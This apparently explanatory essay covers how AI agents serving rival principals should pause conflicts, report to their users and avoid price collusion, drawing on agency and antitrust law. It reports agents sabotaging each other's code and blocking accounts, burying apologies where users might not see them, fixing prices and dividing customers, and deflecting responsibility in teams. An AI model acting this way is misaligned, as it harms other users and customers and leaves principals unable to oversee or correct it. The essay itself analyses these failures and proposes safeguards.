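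An agent shouldn't accept "my user would be fine with that" as proof. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents arrange group meals and trips, 58% of the Opus 5 episodes and 53% of the Sonnet 5 episodes contained at least one claim about a person that the speaker had no grounds for. Another Claude model made these judgements and the researchers didn't check them against human ones, so the exact figures are uncertain. But an agent could easily concede something important because of such a claim. For example, one kind of request in the study was to eat early because of a medication schedule, which another agent might treat as only a preference.

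After the negotiation, the agent must tell its principal what happened. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it has reason to know the principal would want, or that matter to its work. This duty doesn't apply if disclosure would breach a duty to someone else. For lawyers, Rule 1.4(b), published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, also requires explaining a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions about it.

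"Migration conflict resolved" would not meet that standard. A user who replied "great" to it would not have approved the loss of the TypeScript version. A principal can *ratify* (approve afterwards) an unauthorised act, but the approval generally doesn't bind a principal who didn't know the important facts.

### Standstills and concessions

An agent can usually agree on its own authority to a short *standstill*, in which everyone stops and each principal keeps the position they had. Sabotaging colleagues was never part of the agent's job, and its user can still make all the same demands afterwards. If agents had to ask permission before doing anything, they would keep fighting until their users woke up. An agent does need specific authority to make a *concession*, which gives up part of its user's position.

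The table sorts some terms that the three agents might propose.

| Proposed term | What the TypeScript user could lose | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the program until noon | A few hours | Standstill |
| Every agent switches off its hostile code | Nothing the user was entitled to | Standstill |
| The original Python version runs in the meantime | A few hours | Standstill |
| The agents test all three versions and send the users the results | Some computing time | Standstill |
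| The fastest version wins | The move to TypeScript | Concession |
| The losers delete their versions | The work already done | Concession |
| Only the Rust agent keeps administrator rights | The means to resume work | Concession |

If the agents run a performance test to inform their users, everyone is free to ignore the result. The test becomes a concession when the agents promise in advance to obey its result.

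A pause can also turn into a concession when there is a deadline. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, four users each wanted a correction added to a shared program before a release, and the agents couldn't get all four through in time. An agent that agreed to wait until the next morning would have lost its user's place in the release. Lawyers face the same problem when a client must sue by a certain date. If they agree to hold off during talks, they usually also get a written promise that the waiting time won't count toward the deadline.

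The agents also need to agree which version runs during the pause. If the Rust version is live, other people will start to rely on it, and the Rust user will gain from every delay. Restoring the Python version, which they had before the conflict, disappoints all three users equally.

### Whether the agents told their users

In Anthropic's account, many of the agents that made peace admitted what they had done and asked for a human to step in. TechRadar's *Why are paranoid Claude agents launching a turf war* also mentions the requests for human help. Anthropic's account therefore doesn't support the headline of VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other*, which adds that the agents "didn't tell users what they'd done". A published summary of the VentureBeat story mentions concealment only in connection with separate evaluations, in which models' stated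 and actual reasoning often differed.

Anthropic doesn't say that the agents properly informed their users either. The agents' apologies were in shared files and code notes, where a user might not look for days. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the agents that lost the contests told their users they had given up. So neither the headline nor the opposite claim, that the agents were open with the people they worked for, is proven.

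A message may also go unread after it is sent. In the group meals and trips, agents had sent a user's special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of the episodes that ended with an order or booking, but that agent had the request in view when it placed the order in only 47–67% of them. People also miss messages in crowded inboxes, so an agent that needs a decision should contact its user directly and check for a reply.

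### When peace between agents harms other people

Two principals can both be satisfied with an agreement that cheats somebody else. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers' agents agreed minimum prices when they could talk privately, and matched each other's prices using a public list when they couldn't. One agent with a private channel also offered to divide up the customers, writing that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches".

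The game is a version of one that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described in 1883. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller, each seller does best to undercut the others slightly, so prices fall until they barely cover costs. But when the game repeats, sellers can punish anyone who undercuts them.

Suppose *n* sellers keep the price high and share a total profit of *P* in each round. One that undercuts the rest gets almost all of *P* once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If the probability that another round follows is always *d*, keeping the price high is worth *P* / (*n*(1 − *d*)) to each seller. That is at least *P* when

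*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With three sellers, *d* has to be at least 67%, and with eight, at least 87.5%. The sellers don't need to communicate for this to work, as long as they quickly notice when someone cuts a price, which a public list makes easy.

Whether a shared price is legal depends mostly on how the sellers arrived at it. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal between competitors to set minimum prices or divide up customers is illegal whatever its effect on the market, and people who make one can go to prison. But sellers who independently match each other's public prices generally don't violate the act. The agents with the private channel did what the act forbids, while those that used only the public list may have acted legally, although customers overpaid in both cases.

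Competitors can also get into legal trouble for exchanging information without agreeing on anything. US courts consider how recent, detailed and secret the information is and how many companies compete in the market. Government guidance used to treat some exchanges as generally safe, for example when a third party combined figures from at least five companies and the data was more than three months old. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew that guidance in 2023, partly out of concern about what pricing software can do with such data.

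European Union law is stricter about disclosing plans. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits *concerted practices*, in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a formal agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, telling a competitor what you intend to charge will normally break this rule, even if the competitor tells you nothing in return and nobody proves that prices rose. The guidelines also treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the company that uses it, so the company can't avoid liability by blaming the software.

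An agent may put its principal at risk merely by receiving such information. In the *Eturas* case (2016), a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message saying it would limit their online discounts to 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that if an agency knew about the message and didn't object, a court could presume it had joined the arrangement, unless evidence showed otherwise. So if a rival agent writes "we're going to $49 on Monday, how about you?", the agent should object in writing rather than answer or ignore the question. It should also leave the discussion and tell its principal, who may need a lawyer.

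In August 2024, the US government sued RealPage, which makes software for landlords, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their rents and leases and that its software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement the two sides proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and any private data used to train RealPage's models would have to be at least a year old. A neutral intermediary that hears competitors' prices in confidence could create the same problem, even if it never repeats them.

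Using the same software isn't necessarily illegal. In *Gibson v Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program. The customers suing them had not alleged that the program shared the hotels' confidential information. Two shops whose agents are copies of Claude are in a similar position as long as the copies set prices separately. But copies tend to make similar decisions, and it is unclear how courts would treat sellers that chose a common model because they expected it to keep prices high.

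These rules still let agents discuss a lot. The three users of the shared program work for one company, so their agents aren't competitors, and neither are the buyer and seller of a car. If the agents of two online shops are fighting over server time, each can say that its job takes four hours and must finish by six, but shouldn't say that the job is a price update for Monday's sale. The principal's permission wouldn't make that disclosure lawful, because the law protects the shops' customers.

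### A procedure for the shared program

An agent in the shared program can stop the fight without deciding who wins it. The three agents could follow these steps once they have found each other's notes:

1. Stop. Each agent switches off any program that attacks the others, even if they haven't yet agreed to do the same, and leaves the shared program alone.
2. Preserve the work. Each agent saves its version separately, and together they put the Python version back. They keep the logs and a disabled copy of any hostile code, so that people can see what it did.
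3. State the conflict. The agents write one short note that all three accept, such as "Our users have asked for Rust, TypeScript and Go, and the program can use only one."
4. Notify the principals. Each agent sends the note to its own user, along with a report on its own conduct, and asks the other two to confirm that they have done the same.
5. Wait, or apply a rule that someone with authority over all three users has already approved.

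In the fourth step, every agent writes its own report, because agents in a group may each leave the job to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) studied teams of agents that wrote software and consulting proposals. Agents in teams checked less often for safety failures than agents working alone, and were more likely to ignore problems or deflect responsibility for them. Putting one agent in charge of safety reliably helped, but having the agents criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't. Those agents were working together, and rivals presumably have even less reason to volunteer bad news about themselves.

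For the fifth step, a company might have a rule that the person who runs a service chooses its language. Paliskara and colleagues' release test suggests that such rules can work well. Left to themselves, teams of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 agents delivered 81% and 78% of the value of the best possible release. Both reached 97% when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent began by dropping the lowest item. Opus 5 did about as well with the priority order alone. The researchers ran the version with a lead only five times in each of three scenarios, so the exact figure may change with more runs.

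One user still lost out under that rule, as two did in the Mythos 5 contests. But the release manager had the authority to set priorities for everyone, while the Rust agent had no authority over the other two users. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends building such limits into the system so that agents can't negotiate them away. Its suggestions include denying agents administrator rights, halting them automatically when they keep overwriting each other, and having someone outside the group judge whether each task is complete.

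If no rule exists and nobody replies, the agents should keep waiting. The Python service still works, and a day's delay is easier to recover from than a program written in the wrong language. If the service is failing and they can't reach anyone responsible for it, they can make the smallest repair that keeps it running and report that too.

The TypeScript agent's report to its user might read:

> I've paused the move to TypeScript and need a decision from you. Priya's agent is moving the same program to Rust, and Tom's is moving it to Go. I've seen Priya's signed work order but not Tom's. I told both agents your name and that you asked for TypeScript, but not your reasons or your Friday deadline. Priya's agent says she wants a faster service, which I can't confirm. Between 10:05 and 10:50, I mistook their work for an attack, shut down Priya's program 14 times and blocked Tom's account. I've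 removed the script that did this, restored the account and kept the logs. I can't recover a test of Priya's that had been running for 40 minutes, and you may want to apologise to her. We've agreed not to change the program before noon tomorrow. The Python version is running, and I've saved the TypeScript version, which is about 60% complete. I haven't given up your request or agreed to any contest. Could you, Priya and Tom choose a language, or tell me who should? If I don't hear from you by noon, I'll ask the others to extend the pause. If they refuse, I'll message you again before I change anything.

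The agent can write such a report only if it hasn't promised Priya's agent that it will keep her reasons secret from everyone. Before accepting anything in confidence, it should make clear that it will tell its user whatever he needs to know.
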